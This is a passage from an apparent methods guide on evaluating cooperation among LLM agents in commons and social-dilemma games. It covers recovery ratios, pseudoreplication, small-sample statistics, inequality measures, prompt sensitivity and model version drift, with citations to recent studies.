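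| Ordinary catch (S) | Instructed catch (C) | Share of the optimum | Share of the shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 330 | 55% | 40% |
| 150 | 320 | 53% | 38% |
| 590 | 595 | 99% | 50% |
| 590 | 585 | 98% | −50% |
| 590 | 570 | 95% | −200% |

If the instructed catch is 10 fish lower, which could easily happen by chance, the share recovered falls by about 2 percentage points when the ordinary catch is 150, but by 100 points when it is 590.

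Such cases can also dominate an average. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which uses the same formula to score agents that tune machine-learning systems, limits each score to between −1 and 1 for this reason. The same limit here would turn −200% into −100%, but it wouldn't make the 50% and −50% more reliable.

If several environments use the same units, adding up the fish before dividing is better than averaging the ratios. For example, if the instruction raises the catch from 150 to 330 in one pool and lowers it from 590 to 570 in another, the agents gain 160 fish out of a possible 460, or 35%. Averaging the two ratios would give −80%. If the ordinary agents already reach the optimum, the ratio is undefined, and the report should state that there was nothing to recover.

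### How many runs are enough

Ten runs with five agents and twelve months can produce 600 decisions but only ten independent results. If one agent empties the pool in March, all five agents' catches drop to zero for the same reason. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls counting such observations as independent "pseudoreplication" and recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating averages and margins of error.

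*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimates how far language model agents in the same run are from being independent. Groups of eight copies of one model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. In the worst case, counting all eight agents as independent would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of 1.91, so 80 agents in ten runs would provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. In other cases, agents from the same run were no more alike than agents from different runs. Dependence is probably a worse problem in a commons, where one agent can end the game for everyone.

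With only three runs per condition, even a perfect separation isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Suppose every instructed run beats every ordinary run. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the high scores completely from the low ones. A standard two-sided test therefore gives a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues note about their own three-run comparisons. With five runs per condition, there are 252 ways to divide the runs, and a perfect separation gives a p-value below 0.01.

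To judge whether an outcome is reachable, the researcher should define success in advance, for instance as a catch of at least 540 fish. One success is enough to show this, but if none of the runs succeeds, the agents might still succeed occasionally. Let p be their true success rate. The chance of no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

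| Runs without a success | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Surgeons face the same problem when a new technique hasn't yet caused any complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* restates a shortcut, published by the statistician Hanley in 1983, that puts the upper limit on the complication rate at about 3/n. The shortcut works well for 30 runs but is inaccurate for five, where it gives 60%, so small experiments need the exact formula.

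Even 59 failures put an upper bound on the success rate only for the prompt and settings the researcher used. A different wording might still produce a success.

Readers need both the average and the best run to see that the agents in the made-up results can manage the pool but usually don't. Four of the instructed groups caught 600 fish, and the other six caught 200 or less. The best run shows that 600 was reachable. The average of 330 is what someone who deploys many such groups should expect per group, even though no single group caught close to that.

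The average is also imprecise. By the usual formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 500 fish, so even if the ordinary average were exactly 150, the share of the shortfall recovered could be anywhere from 3% to 77%.

The best run tends to improve as the researcher adds runs. A group that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs and a 99.5% chance in 50. Best runs are therefore comparable only when each condition has the same number of runs. Reporting how often random choices would succeed also helps. Four agents that pick among four slots at random all get different slots 9% of the time, so they have a 63% chance of doing it at least once in ten runs.

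### Skills that matter only when goals conflict

If every agent serves the group, no agent has to detect exploitation, make a credible commitment or punish a cheat. In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, a group where everybody contributes never has to decide whether punishing a free rider is worth the cost. A perfect score in that game from agents told to cooperate therefore doesn't measure how well they would make that decision.

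Exploitation may not lower the score. Suppose one agent in the fish pool insists on taking 14 fish a month. The other four can each take 9, which keeps the monthly total at 50, so the group still catches the full 600 over the year. The greedy agent ends up with 168 fish and the others with 108 each. The four are doing what their instruction requires, since resisting would reduce the total unless it changed the greedy agent's behavior.

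Some evidence suggests that models don't use punishment well. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games with known optima. In one, two groups of five drew on the same pool, and in another version, agents could also pay to punish members of their own group. According to the paper, such punishment reduces overuse by 30% to 60% in experiments with people. When the models could punish, they ended up about 0.05 further from the optimum, on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the selfish equilibrium. Agents couldn't punish the other group, though, so even skillful punishment could have solved only part of the problem.

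A follow-up can test these skills by keeping the agents' individual goals and changing the rules. Tewolde and colleagues did this with six models in four social dilemmas, telling each agent to maximize its own points. They rescaled the payoffs so that agents get 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round, no changes | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 |
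| New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 0.32 |
| New partners each round, with a record that also covers their earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Contracts brought selfish agents most of the way to full cooperation, but the agents had to propose and vote on the contracts themselves, which takes a separate skill. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In a trust game, where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return, the figure was only 50% to 67% for most models. A run in which agents are told to cooperate wouldn't reveal that weakness, because agents that share a goal don't need a contract.

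### Unfamiliar partners

Many instructed runs use self-play, but agents in the real world will often meet different models with different goals, and may never meet the same one twice. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the average payoff fell from 0.59 with regular partners to 0.32 when partners changed every round. Each average has a margin of about 0.14, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

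Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium for selfish agents, whether their partners stay the same or change, if the game is likely enough to continue. When partners change, agents have to reward a new one for how it treated other agents, and these models didn't. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

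The mix of models also affects the outcome. The researchers used the payoffs from their matches to simulate a population whose users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. With regular partners, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under the same rules, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the mix.

A researcher can therefore repeat the instructed condition with mixed groups. Six models can fill the five places in the fish pool in 252 ways, which is too many to test thoroughly, so it makes sense to start with the mix most likely in deployment. The researcher can also replace the instructed agents with ordinary ones, one at a time. If the catch collapses after the first replacement, the group's success depends on every agent adopting the goal. The result is much more useful to somebody who can't control all the agents if the catch survives three replacements.

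### Who gets the fish

A sum doesn't show how the catch is divided, so a year in which one agent catches 400 fish and the other four catch 50 each counts the same as a year in which all five catch 120 each.

The simplest remedy is to report a measure of inequality next to the total. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group gets everything. For the two years above, it is 0 and 0.47. For completed tasks, Yadav and colleagues reported 0.04 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.44 for GPT-4.1-mini. The 0.44 may not reflect unfair behavior, because GPT-4.1-mini's groups completed only about 12 tasks, and chance alone would spread 12 tasks unevenly over ten agents.

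Another option is to check whether everyone gained. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports the joint reward as a share of the maximum, the Gini coefficient, and whether both players did better than they could have without interacting. That last check is useful but lenient, since even the agents with 50 fish in the unequal year did better than the 20 they would have had after an immediate collapse.

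Mechanisms that raise the total can also leave it divided less equally, which an average doesn't show. Under contracts, the average was 0.80 on the scale used by Tewolde and colleagues, but the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice," earned 0.56.

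If fairness matters in its own right, the researcher can add a condition that tells agents to maximize the smallest individual catch. In the fish pool, the best plan for this goal is for each agent to catch 120 fish, which also gives the highest total. A group that succeeds at one goal and fails at the other may have trouble dividing the fish rather than managing the pool. If the two goals require different plans in another environment, the researcher needs to compute a separate optimum for each.

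### Small changes of wording

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. When they rewrote the agents' persona in a different format but tried to keep its content the same, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98% to 23%. Changing how the prompt framed the game had a smaller effect, of 3 to 19 percentage points depending on the model.

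The persona had a larger effect when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Against four scripted opponents, the same rewrite changed the model's cooperation rate by only 27 points on average. Two copies can react to each other's defections, so a small initial difference can grow. Interaction also increased the effect for models from the Claude and Gemini families, but reduced it for DeepSeek. Testing a prompt on one agent is therefore a poor way to predict its effect on a group.

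Translation can also affect cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), agents' cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which also used a public goods game, found that the effects of wording differed between models without a consistent pattern, which makes them harder to correct for. But not every rewrite matters. Kumar and colleagues tried a second prompt design in their games and found no effect.

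None of these studies varied an instruction to maximize joint welfare, so it is unclear how sensitive the test is to wording. The best safeguard is to write perhaps five versions of the goal before any runs, check that they contain the same information, and report the results for each. If the agents fail under all five, it becomes more plausible that they can't reach the outcome. For a claim about how well agents usually respond to a group goal, the number of versions matters as well as the number of runs, because even a hundred runs with one version are evidence only about that version.

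### When the models change

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four single-round games run by Tewolde and colleagues, while the newer models nearly always defected. A prediction of the newer models' ordinary behavior based on GPT-4o would have been badly wrong. An instructed ceiling can change just as easily, because a new model may be better at planning, less willing to adopt the group's goal, or both.

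A model can also change while keeping its name, or be renamed halfway through an experiment. In one comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran the interacting DeepSeek agents under the name "deepseek-chat" and the non-interacting ones under "deepseek-v4-flash," and they had no record of the exact versions. Part of the difference between the two conditions could therefore come from using different models. The same could happen to a researcher who runs the ordinary condition in spring and adds the instructed condition in autumn.

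Alternating between conditions over the same few days largely prevents this. The report should also give the exact model version, the dates and the full prompts, so others can repeat the test when a new version appears. With open-weight models, researchers can keep the weights and rerun the original agents years later.

Repeating a small game takes fairly little time and text. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyze data and write scientific reports, and their games typically ran 67 times faster than the report tasks and used a thirty-eighth of the text. Models that put more effort into a coordination game also tended to write more accurate reports in teams. Those game scores came from ordinary play, so the ordinary score is worth updating even apart from its use as the test's baseline.
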